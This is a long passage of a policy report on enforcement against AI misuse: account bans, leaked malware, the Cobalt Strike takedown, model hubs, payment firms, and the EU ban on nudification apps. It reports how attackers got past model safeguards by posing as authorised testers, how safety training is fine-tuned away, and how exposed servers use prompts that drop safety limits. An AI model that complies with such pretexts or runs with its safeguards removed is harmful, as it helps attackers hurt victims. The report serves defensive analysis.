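Anthropic says that in every case it stopped the activity, improved its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that it banned the accounts each time. This general summary mentions no arrests, but that doesn't show the referrals failed, because police often need years to build a hacking case, as they did after the attack on Transport for London. No company publishes how many of its referrals lead to a charge, so outsiders can't tell whether the intelligence helps.

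### Fourteen break-ins and ten flags

The case of the attacker in Addis Ababa shows how much misuse a company can miss on its own service. OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions, in which the two hosted models he used, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, flagged only ten policy violations. Some sessions were harmless, such as the one about his CV, so these figures don't give a detection rate, but ten flags is still very few for 14 break-ins.

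Help Net Security reports that his prompts were often as vague as "recon this", an instruction to survey a target. Hired security testers make the same request, and a model usually can't check from the conversation whether the system's owner has agreed to the test.

Most of the flags came after he had stolen the data, when he asked how to make money from it. A tester has no reason to sell a client's data, so these requests revealed an intent that the earlier ones had not. A late flag could still be useful if it led staff to read the earlier sessions and warn the victims. OpenAI makes a similar argument for looking across conversations, since a single one often doesn't show harmful intent. But a pattern can also mislead, because a busy testing firm probes many unrelated companies too.

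Closing the account would not have solved the problem either, because the attacker had other stolen copies of Claude Code besides the software developer's. A ban might have cut off the developer first, and the attacker could have switched to another copy. Neither Help Net Security nor Uren mentions an arrest.

### Should companies do this work?

One objection is that private firms act as police without the checks that apply to police. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, about one in ten of those appealed. That rate can't be applied to all bans, because people who think they were treated unfairly are more likely to appeal. Still, tens of thousands of people temporarily lost access by mistake, with no court involved.

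The bans cover far more than crime, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Losing an account is also a much smaller penalty than a conviction. A company must be able to stop a customer who is attacking others, and no court could hear millions of cases in six months. A fast ban with a real right of appeal seems a reasonable compromise.

Referrals to the police deserve more care. After Tumbler Ridge, companies know that the public will blame them for failing to report a user, but few people will hear about a report they should not have made. That pushes them towards over-reporting people such as novelists and angry teenagers. A referral abroad can also bypass the checks in mutual legal assistance, including dual criminality. If a company volunteered a user's name to a government that jails its critics, no judge would have asked whether the user's conduct was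 a crime at home.

The second objection is that finding a few offenders means scanning everyone. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10,000 of them offenders, and its software flags 90% of the offenders and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 offenders and about a million innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be an offender. Real systems may do much better or worse. But when offenders are rare, even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms, so a person should review each flag before the company reports anyone.

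Privacy and enforcement conflict over how long companies should store prompts. Keeping every prompt for a year would help police in cases the company missed, but it would also create a huge store of medical questions, business plans and private worries that hackers could steal and governments could demand. It is better to store most conversations briefly, keep flagged ones longer, and let police quickly request that data be preserved, though this works only if police learn to make those requests within days.

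### Do banned users switch to downloaded models?

The last objection is that a banned user may download an open-weight model and use it without a company monitoring them. Such displacement is plausible, but evidence that offenders have switched because of bans is hard to find.

In the known cases, people used more than one hosted account or service. The Addis Ababa attacker had his stolen copies of Claude, and the hacker of the Mexican agencies reportedly used ChatGPT as well. In June 2026, OpenAI banned two groups of accounts that it believed people in China were using for influence campaigns. According to AI Catalog, OpenAI called their choice of American AI over Chinese models ironic. They preferred a service that could ban them even though good open-weight models were available in China.

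Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that hackers mostly use closed models, but this doesn't settle the matter because the group worked from logs left by tools for cloud-based models. A proper test would track what offenders used after they were banned. AI companies can't do this alone because they can't see what users do after leaving hosted services, but police could check the computers they seize.

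Displacement may well grow as downloadable models improve, although for now most people who want the best ones still have to rent computers.

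## What can enforcement do once a model can be downloaded?

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can take them out of circulation. Police can still arrest people who misuse the model, close services that sell access to it and trace stolen money, but only one offender or service at a time. They have faced similar problems with leaked malware and pirated copies of a security-testing tool.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

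A model's weights are data in a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone who has a copy can make more for almost nothing, so seizing a thousand of them barely affects the supply. De Gregorio points out that bans and request limits stop working once people run the weights themselves. If an offender does that on their own machine, no provider has a log for the police to request.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of a language model called LLaMA only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a file-sharing network, where users download pieces from one another and there is no central server to seize. Meta asked websites to remove copies, and some did, but the model remained easy to find.

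Users can deliberately train away a published model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose sometimes accidentally damages its safety training too, and that standard tests often miss the change. De Gregorio considers it technically infeasible to require developers to prevent modification, since it happens on other people's computers. An offender doesn't need to know how to remove the safeguards, because others publish versions with them already removed.

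### What followed four leaks of criminal code

Criminals' own software has leaked several times, and the results are a guide to what happens when everyone can copy a harmful tool.

| Code | Became public | Known variants | What happened to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus, which steals bank logins | May 2011 | At least eight named families | The main author, charged in 2014, is still free |
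| Mirai, which takes over cameras and routers | September 2016 | Hundreds | Three men pleaded guilty in 2017 and avoided prison |
| Babuk, ransomware | September 2021 | Ten ransomware families by May 2023 | An alleged leading member, charged in 2023, was in Russia |
| LockBit builder, which produces ready-made ransomware | September 2022 | Hundreds of separate files by 2023 | The alleged main developer is in Russia; another was arrested in Israel |

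The variant counts for Babuk and LockBit aren't comparable because researchers counted different things. The security firm SentinelOne counted groups of ransomware that shared Babuk's code for attacking virtual servers. Kaspersky examined 396 individual LockBit files and found that 312 came from the leaked builder.

Zeus lasted the longest. Its Russian author, Evgeniy Bogachev, had sold it for thousands of dollars, but after the leak anyone with some programming skill could build a competing product. The most successful of these, Citadel, infected about 11 million computers, according to American prosecutors. Norway extradited one of Citadel's developers, Mark Vartanyan, and an American court sentenced him in 2017 to five years in prison. By then, criminals had largely moved on to other malware. Another descendant of Zeus, Zloader, reappeared in late 2023, twelve years after the leak and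 more than a year after Microsoft disrupted it.

Paras Jha, the American student who wrote Mirai, published the code himself. This probably helped him hide, because possessing the code no longer showed that someone had written it. Three weeks later, another attacker used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and cut off much of the United States from sites such as Twitter and Netflix. After their arrest, Jha and his two partners helped the FBI with other cases, but their convictions did not remove the copies. Nearly a decade on, Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* describes hundreds of variants. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* for January to June 2026 still recorded 254 servers controlling Mirai botnets, and another 594 for Aisuru, a newer botnet built on Mirai's code.

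The LockBit builder undermined the police seizure of LockBit's servers in February 2024, because people who already had the builder didn't need those servers to make ransomware. Within days, the security firm Sophos saw attackers using ransomware made with it. That June, a group called Brain Cipher used the builder to disable an Indonesian national data centre, disrupting more than 200 government bodies.

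Arresting authors thus had little effect on code that other people already held, but arresting someone who used the code could help that person's victims more. Dutch police caught a man in Amsterdam who was using a Babuk variant called Tortilla, and in January 2024 security firms released a free tool that used the recovered key to unlock his victims' files.

In one way, leaked malware is easier to deal with than open-weight AI models. Defenders can study the code, and antivirus programs can block anything that resembles it, since hardly anyone has a good reason to run malware such as Zeus. A general AI model, however, has millions of lawful users, and an attack that it helped to plan may leave no trace of the model on the victim's computer. But leaked malware works immediately, while most models need a person or extra software to turn their answers into an attack.

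### Cobalt Strike: a campaign against pirated copies

The campaign against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike is a closer comparison, because security testers use the tool legitimately to imitate attacks on clients who have hired them. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, the tool dates back to 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020.

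The tool runs a small program called Beacon on the target computer and sends it instructions from a control server. A tester can use Beacon to explore the network, copy files and install more software, and a ransomware gang wants to do the same things. Criminals altered older versions to work without a licence and traded them on illegal marketplaces. The National Crime Agency says these copies let people with little or no technical expertise launch damaging attacks, partly because the legitimate product comes with training guides and videos.

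In 2021 attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*. Criminals used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* links ransomware associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

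Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which hospitals and other health bodies share warnings, sued together. Their claims included copyright infringement, since the criminals had copied and changed Fortra's software and misused some of Microsoft's. In March 2023 a federal court in New York let them seize and block infrastructure connected to the pirated copies, so they could redirect domains and send notices to hosting firms without waiting for anyone to identify the criminals.

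Police had been preparing a separate operation, Operation Morpheus, since 2021. The National Crime Agency led it, and it involved more than 40 coordination meetings and almost 1.2 million technical clues, such as network addresses, which companies shared through a common platform (Europol, 2024). Between 24 and 28 June 2024, police and their partners alerted hosting companies in 27 countries to 690 addresses, and 593 of these (86%) were offline by the end of the week. Police took down some of the servers directly.

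### Did the campaign work?

In March 2025, Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years and that the partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between finding a pirated copy and taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra has an interest in this result and doesn't give the underlying counts.

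Independent figures also show a fall, but a less steady one. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024) reports that misuse of Cobalt Strike fell by 41% in that period. Operation Morpheus took place in the last week of the period, so it can't explain most of the drop, though the court campaign may have contributed. But in the second half of 2025, Spamhaus counted 3,451 Cobalt Strike control servers, more than for any other malicious tool, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting 80% fall. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the company's detections of this type of attack tool.

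The biggest recorded drop came in the first half of 2026, when Spamhaus' count of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 68% to 1,110. Over the same period, servers running Sliver, a free testing tool with similar uses, rose from 1,904 to 3,008. Spamhaus doesn't determine whether enforcement or a change in criminals' preferences caused the drop. Switching to Sliver could explain at most 47% of it, even if every additional Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike server.

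The combined number of control servers for Cobalt Strike, Sliver and a third testing tool, Havoc, fell from 5,870 to 4,475. That 24% drop was slightly smaller than the 30% drop in control servers of all kinds. The campaign probably made pirated Cobalt Strike harder to use, but these figures don't show that it reduced hacking with testing tools overall.

### What open-weight models lack

The campaign depended on several conditions that open weights mostly don't meet.

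| Condition | Pirated Cobalt Strike | Open weights on rented computers | Open weights on the offender's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators can find the server | Yes, because infected computers must be able to reach it | Only if the user leaves the model open to the internet | Only through the same mistake |
| The copy itself is unlawful | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| The owner can tell bad copies from good ones | Yes | No | No |
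| A company can switch the copy off | The hosting firm | The hosting firm | No one |

Licences made a large difference because Fortra's program puts a number from the customer's licence into each Beacon, which helps investigators separate paying testers from criminals. But a developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone permission to download them, so a criminal's copy is identical to a hospital's. The developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms are enforceable. They mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

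It also helped that American courts could act against the seized domains, which a Fortra executive told Cybersecurity Dive were generally under American jurisdiction. Fortra could also improve the security of new versions while criminals were stuck with old ones. An old open-weight model falls behind newer models too, but its developer can't make the downloaded copies worse.

Some model servers are visible, though. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a search with the internet-scanning company Censys for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 exposed computers in 130 countries. About 23,000 of these computers produced most of the activity. At least 201 of the exposed computers used standard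 instructions that tell the model to drop its safety limits.

Strangers can use these computers without paying or logging in. Many of the owners probably allowed this by mistake, so owning one isn't enough to make someone a suspect. SentinelOne couldn't classify the type of network behind 19% of the computers, and it concludes that no central action could turn them all off. Closing them would stop some free misuse, but the weights would still be available to everyone.

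Sliver is therefore a better match for open weights than Cobalt Strike, and so is AdaptixC2, another free testing tool. The Record's *Open-source AdaptixC2 hacking tool has fans in Russian cybercrime underground* reports that criminals have used AdaptixC2 in ransomware campaigns. The security firm Silent Push linked its main developer to Russian criminal circles, but eSecurity Planet's *AdaptixC2* reports that the firm hasn't conclusively proved he took part in any attack. Because the tool is free, there are no pirated copies to pursue, and investigators have to show what a particular person did with it.

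### Crimes committed with open-weight models

The clearest evidence of crime with open-weight models concerns sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. It assessed about half and judged that 2,978 broke British law. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make the images offline. The Wisconsin man prosecuted over such images allegedly used a downloadable model.

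Public reports of hacking often leave out where the model ran, or even which model it was.

| Case | Model | Where the model ran | Real attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hacking groups, May to August 2026 | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Not disclosed for DeepSeek | Yes |
| Automated hacking tool, June 2026 | Requested several models, four of them open-weight | A stranger's exposed server | No, practice systems only |
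| PromptLock ransomware, August 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b | Locally, through Ollama | No, a university demonstration |

The strongest of these cases comes from the security firm CrowdStrike. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, the groups attacked government targets in Brazil and Colombia and compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine healthcare. They worked in different languages, including Chinese, Russian and Indonesian. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access to models on its own servers, so the groups may have used DeepSeek without downloading anything. They often got past the models' safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised testing, so they may not have needed altered weights.

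CrowdStrike could study all four groups because they had left their AI systems open on the internet, so a group that locked its server or ran a model at home would not be in the sample. The case shows that criminals use open-weight models, but not how often.

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a tool that used somebody else's exposed Ollama server to plan attacks. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the security firm Sysdig could record how it worked. The models it requested included a version of Meta's Llama with the safeguards removed. Every target was a private practice system, and Clark leaves open whether the tool had a legitimate purpose, but taking a stranger's computing power is illegal either way.

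PromptLock shows that a demonstration can easily look like a crime. The security firm ESET found the program on a public malware-checking site and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. *PromptLock First AI-Powered Ransomware Uses Ollama API for Dynamic Attacks* (Apostol, 2025) called the samples a proof of concept. One clue was the ransom address, which ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first AI-powered ransomware* says belonged to the unidentified creator of Bitcoin. Researchers at New York University later said they had built PromptLock as an experiment. The experiment showed that ransomware can use a local model to write its attack code, but nobody has documented a victim.

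Several other cases don't belong in the table because nobody has shown that they involved open weights. In early 2026 a ransomware group used malware that IBM considers likely to be AI-generated, but the model that wrote it isn't publicly known. The three break-ins described in *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026) involved open-source AI tools, but such tools can also send requests to a hosted model. Recorded Future (2026) found that criminals who used AI in malware during the first half of the year mostly improved existing methods and did not run fully autonomous attacks.

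### Removing a harmful model after 5,000 downloads

Suppose a man fine-tunes an open-weight model to write ransomware and uploads it to a model hub. The police notice after ten days and the hub removes the file, but 5,000 people have already downloaded it.

New visitors can no longer get the model from that page, and programs that automatically fetch it from there stop working. The hub can also block exact copies by comparing each new upload with the removed file. But all 5,000 downloaded copies still work, and anyone who has one can share it through another site or a file-sharing network. Compressing the model to fit a smaller computer, which honest users routinely do, also produces a file that no longer matches the removed one.

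Suppose a hub removes a model after 5,000 downloads. If one in a hundred downloaders intends to commit a crime, 50 offenders keep the model. Suppose also that, without the removal, another 20,000 people, including 200 offenders, would have downloaded it over the following year. If half of those offenders find it elsewhere, the removal keeps it from the other 100. Removal is therefore worthwhile even though it can't undo the first 5,000 downloads. Speed matters a great deal, because only about five offenders would have had a copy if the hub had acted after 500 downloads.

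The uploader is the easiest person to find, since the hub may have their email address, network address and payment details. A file built mainly to write ransomware could support a misuse-of-devices charge if prosecutors can prove the uploader's intent. Police can also look for people who upload the model again or sell access to it.

The downloaders are much harder to pursue. The hub's log might contain thousands of network addresses, some shared by a whole university or hidden behind a privacy service. On these assumptions, 99% of the people behind them are innocent, including researchers who wanted to study the model, so downloading the model would be a poor reason to search anyone's home. The log is more useful if, say, a hospital is later attacked and the police already suspect someone, because a matching address can support the case.

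The 50 offenders also differ in where they run the model. Some use rented computers, which leaves account and billing records, and the hosting firm can shut down their copy if someone reports it. Others use their own machines and leave no further trace until they attack someone, sell something or talk about what they are doing.

### What remains within reach

Even a highly automated attack involves a person and some infrastructure. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* describes an attack from June 2026 in which an AI agent ran more than 600 pieces of code and fixed one failed step in 31 seconds. But a person had chosen the victim, set up the control server and obtained another server for the stolen data. The agent used a password that somebody had probably stolen earlier. Each of these steps could leave evidence, whichever kind of model the agent used.

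Victims can also look for intruders on their own systems and preserve logs without any foreign government's help. In the case IBM studied, the malware kept the attackers connected to a server for more than a week, which is long enough for an alert defender to notice and perhaps for police to get a preservation order to a hosting firm.

Enforcers can also pursue stolen money, because offenders have to move it through exchanges or banks no matter what software they used. This is how the Binance thieves lost control of almost half of what they stole.

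Paid services may be the best target, because a seller has to be easy for customers to find. In November 2024 Danish police arrested a man who ran a website selling access to AI-generated sexual images of children. The investigation identified 273 suspected users, and in February 2025 police in 19 countries arrested 25 people, according to Europol. His website, customers and payments led police to people in other countries without their needing to know whether he made the images with a hosted or a downloaded model.

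Rented computers matter most for the largest models, which don't fit on a home machine. A hosting firm can cut off the customer and preserve the disk as evidence. As home hardware improves and small models become more capable, fewer offenders will need to rent, so hosting firms will probably become less useful to enforcement.

### Is enforcement against tools futile?

Uren argues that governments should prepare for everyone having a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their desk, and should focus on defending computer systems. Kimi K3.1 Pro has already matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, though it is too large to run on an ordinary desktop.

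The Cobalt Strike figures support him. Fortra owned the tool, courts helped, and police in several countries spent years on the problem, yet Spamhaus still found more than 1,000 control servers in early 2026, and a free alternative had taken first place. Given that result under good conditions, trying to remove a lawful model that anyone may copy looks hopeless. Trying would also burden the honest majority of users, who are easier to find than criminals because they don't hide.

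A measure can be useful without stopping everyone. The National Crime Agency complained that pirated Cobalt Strike helped people without skills, and such people are hindered most when a tool becomes unreliable or hard to find. Booter customers, many of them young beginners, were also easier to discourage than ransomware gangs. Beginners also matter more now. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the next year.

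But friction only works if offenders can't easily avoid it. Ollama makes installing a small model about as easy as installing any other program, so removing one model from one website hardly inconveniences even a beginner. Turning that model into a dependable hacking system takes more skill, at least for now. Many beginners will prefer to buy a finished product, such as Xanthorox, or use a stolen account for a hosted model. Police can repeatedly disrupt those sellers, pose as them, and warn their customers.

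The argument that enforcement is futile applies to general weights that thousands of people already hold, but it is much weaker for the businesses that make those weights easy to misuse. A skilled gang that runs its own models doesn't need such a business, so police have to rely on the servers it attacks from, the money it moves and the mistakes its members make.

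## Can payment firms, hosts and model hubs be made to stop misuse?

Payment firms, hosts and model hubs can stop some misuse, mostly where offenders need them to earn money or find customers and can't easily replace them. They can do very little about a free model that someone has already downloaded. These businesses are intermediaries, which offenders depend on but which aren't part of the crime.

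Enforcers turn to intermediaries because thousands of offenders may use the same few companies, so one decision can affect them all. A card network or cloud company has staff, offices and bank accounts in countries where a court can reach it, even if its customer lives in Moscow. Like an AI company, it can also usually close a customer's account under its own terms.

### The banks behind spam

The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 study of shops that used spam to sell medicines, herbal products, replica watches and pirated software. To find the part of the business that would be hardest to replace, researchers followed the links in the emails, bought goods from the shops and recorded which bank received each card payment.

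| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk, from about 900 registrars |
| Hosting | One Romanian company had over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of hosts, some costing $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks of checks, plus set-up fees |

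The researchers kept buying for four months after the study. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared. Pressing these banks directly looked too slow, and some of the sales may have been legal where the banks were. The researchers therefore suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to those banks, since issuers could update a blacklist faster than a seller could open a new account.

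The study could only estimate what blocking the payments would do, because nobody had blocked them. It also dates from a time when few customers could pay in cryptocurrency.

### PayPal and the booters

*Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes a test in which researchers worked with PayPal against the accounts that booters used to receive money. They found that the method needs constant monitoring because booters open new accounts. They also found that it pushes booters towards payment methods that are harder to block, such as Bitcoin, which some already accepted when the test began.

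The analysis covered 23 stable booters, all of which used at least one PayPal account after the action started. It may understate the effect because it left out any booter that gave up PayPal straight away. Booters that lost PayPal probably also lost many young customers who had never bought cryptocurrency. But the business survived, since the FBI still had dozens of large booters to seize seven years later.

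Websites that sell AI misuse can make the same switch. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* examined services that turn ordinary photographs into nude images and found that they take both credit cards and cryptocurrency.

### Hosts and registrars that ignore complaints

Some hosting firms attract criminals by promising to ignore complaints. Enforcers can still pressure the companies these firms depend on. In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian host whose servers controlled much of the world's spam. Spam fell by more than half almost overnight, then returned to its old level within about four months as the spammers rebuilt elsewhere.

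Governments have also tried sanctions. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host used by ransomware gangs. Aeza moved some of its infrastructure to a company registered in Britain, which the United States sanctioned in November. A host that keeps changing its name and suppliers is less reliable, but criminal customers are used to moving.

Registrars are easier to discipline because most need accreditation from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act on good evidence that a domain is spreading malware or phishing. The contracts don't cover national endings such as .ru. When China tightened the rules for .cn domains in late 2009, spammers moved to .ru.

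Someone who misuses downloaded weights on rented computers can turn to an uncooperative host. This probably works better for small models than for the largest ones, which need expensive chips that a cheap spam host has had no reason to buy.

### How model hubs handle complaints

A hub usually acts after somebody reports a model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, compared the rules of Hugging Face with those of Civitai, a hub that specialises in image models. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represents and let users report violations, but the researchers still found almost 200 deepfake models there.

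Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive images of real people and let people request the removal of their likeness, but its rules didn't clearly prohibit models that could make such images. An uploader could comply by choosing sample pictures for the model's page that were neither sexual nor suggestive. One model's page had no explicit pictures, but according to its description, the creator had trained the model on sexual material.

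When a hub relies on complaints, a victim has to learn that a model exists before she can report it. Hubs can do better when they look for violations themselves. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for generating photorealistic images of minors.

### Almost 35,000 deepfake models

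By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that enable an existing image model to depict something new, such as a particular person's face, without changing its original weights. According to guides and descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues read, making a LoRA can take as few as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

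The researchers also checked 2,083 deepfake models from both hubs by hand and judged that 96% targeted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These numbers measure the supply of models better than the harm done with them. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", though they had good reason to hide a sexual purpose from the hub. The researchers made no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can count the images people made with the models they downloaded. One person may have downloaded hundreds of models, and each model can produce any number of images.

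Uploading was concentrated. Of the 2,804 people who had shared a celebrity model, 1,397 had shared just one, and the other half had shared 96% of the models. One account had uploaded 975. Banning the busiest accounts would have cut off much of the new supply, at least until their owners opened new accounts.

Cutting off the uploaders' income would have achieved much less, because most of them were giving their work away. Civitai let users tip creators in its own currency, Buzz, and the tips for all these models came to roughly $1,500. Spammers needed a bank because they were running a business, but in this case only the hub needed the money.

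### Civitai loses its card processor

Payment firms used that dependence in the spring of 2025. Under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and stopped creators from earning money on images of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes didn't satisfy its card processor. On 20 May Civitai announced that it would lose card payments on the 23rd, and the processor left a day early, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025).

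On 22 May Civitai went much further and began removing every model and image based on a real person. In its notice to users, *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. But the deadline of a few days came from the payment talks. More than two years of complaints and bad publicity had not produced a rule like this.

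404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. Others moved to Tensor.Art, a smaller hub that restricted models of celebrities that July, also under pressure from payment firms.

The 5,000 models that moved to Hugging Face equal about 15% of the number on Civitai five months before the ban. The true share was probably lower, because uploaders had been adding more than 2,000 models a month to Civitai. So the ban seems to have made most of these models harder to find, though uncounted copies may circulate in private groups.

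Civitai also found a way to keep both its adult content and its card payments. Its main site accepted cryptocurrency and bank transfers, and Civitai (2025) announced in October that a separate site with tamer content would take cards.

### When the hub also runs the model

Hugging Face stores model files and also hosts Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. Because these models are hosted, Hugging Face has far more control over their use than over the use of downloaded models.

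In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published an audit of the most prominent image-editing Spaces. Seven of the top nine models undressed a woman when given a plain six-word request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. The group also set up its own Spaces to see what people asked for. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* reports that 73% of requests were sexual and that most of those were to undress or sexualise somebody. Only 3% of the audited Spaces showed any sign of checking their output.

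The 73% figure covers only visitors to a few unfiltered tools, not all Hugging Face users. The hub could still respond by requiring filters on Spaces that edit photographs of people, without recalling any model weights.

A filter has to do more than detect nudity, because some people make sexual images of themselves or of consenting partners. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul propose checking whether the person in the original photograph is still recognisable in the explicit result. This check separates images of real people from images of invented ones, but it can't show whether the person agreed.

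### Whom the EU ban covers

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. According to the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the ban if its system's purpose is to make such images. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result that requires no significant technical modification. This second condition can apply to general image tools.

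A user breaks the ban only by using a system for this purpose. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, reads the ban as covering private individuals. That seems doubtful, because the act has exempted purely personal, non-professional use from its duties for users. A teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph is more likely to fall under national criminal law than under the ban.

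How the ban applies to open weights is unsettled. Alexandersson points out that the act's usual exception for open-source software doesn't cover banned systems, so a person who adapts an open-weight model and offers a finished undressing tool can be liable. It is less clear whether the ban covers sharing the weights alone, since it refers to AI systems and a file of weights is only one part of a system. Stan reports the argument that the ban misses the point because the tools are on Hugging Face. That argument is overstated for Spaces, which are working systems, but stronger for downloads.

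Other countries have mostly targeted the images. The American Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes platforms remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. When Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* appeared, neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing the tools. The British government announced plans for such a ban in December 2025.

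### How regulators reach a foreign app

The AI Act applies to any company that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But a fine is harder to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but for small firms it is whichever is lower, so a nudification site with a turnover of €500,000 would risk at most €35,000.

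Regulators therefore need help from the companies through which foreign apps reach users. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It asked under the Digital Services Act, which lets it fine the largest platforms, but these were requests for information, not orders to remove apps.

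App stores can remove a foreign app without its owner's cooperation, but they have to recognise it first. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) reports that Apple and Google have begun removing apps that advertise undressing, but that most of the general face-swapping apps tested were also unsafe. A developer can avoid a ban based on advertising by changing the advertisement.

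Websites don't need an app store. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. Their main precaution was asking users to confirm that they had consent. Tests of ten sites used a picture of an invented woman to avoid harming a real one. No site rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

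It is too soon to judge the law after one morning, and the tests don't prove that the sites broke it, because the woman didn't exist. But a tick-box is not a reliable safeguard. The sites also relied on mainstream companies that European regulators can reach, including Cloudflare and Google. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download Qwen, but a site with millions of visitors still needs companies like Cloudflare and Google.

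Even perfect enforcement in Europe would leave most of the business intact, because the EU accounted for only 6.3 million of the ten sites' more than 38 million visits in October. Similarly, when Australia's online safety regulator formally warned the British company behind several popular nudification sites in 2025, the company blocked Australian visitors but kept operating elsewhere.

### Identity checks for rented computers

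In January 2024, the American government proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Banks already do similar checks under "know your customer" rules.

If the man in Kenya ran a downloaded model on rented computers, an identity check could reveal that he was on a sanctions list or that the same company had banned him before. It would also give police a verified name to request from the Dutch hosting firm, which now has only the name he chose to give. The check would fail if he used stolen documents, a front company or a hacked account. North Korea's IT workers get through job interviews with borrowed identities, so a cloud company's check is unlikely to stop them.

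An identity check also shows who rents a machine but not what the machine does. A rule could require companies to look more closely at large customers, but misuse needs little computing power.

| Use | Computing needed | Would a rule for large customers catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 10²⁶ operations or more, on thousands of chips | Yes |
| Running the largest open-weight model | About a dozen data-centre chips | Only if the limit is very low |
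| Making a deepfake LoRA | About 10¹⁷ operations, on one graphics card | No |

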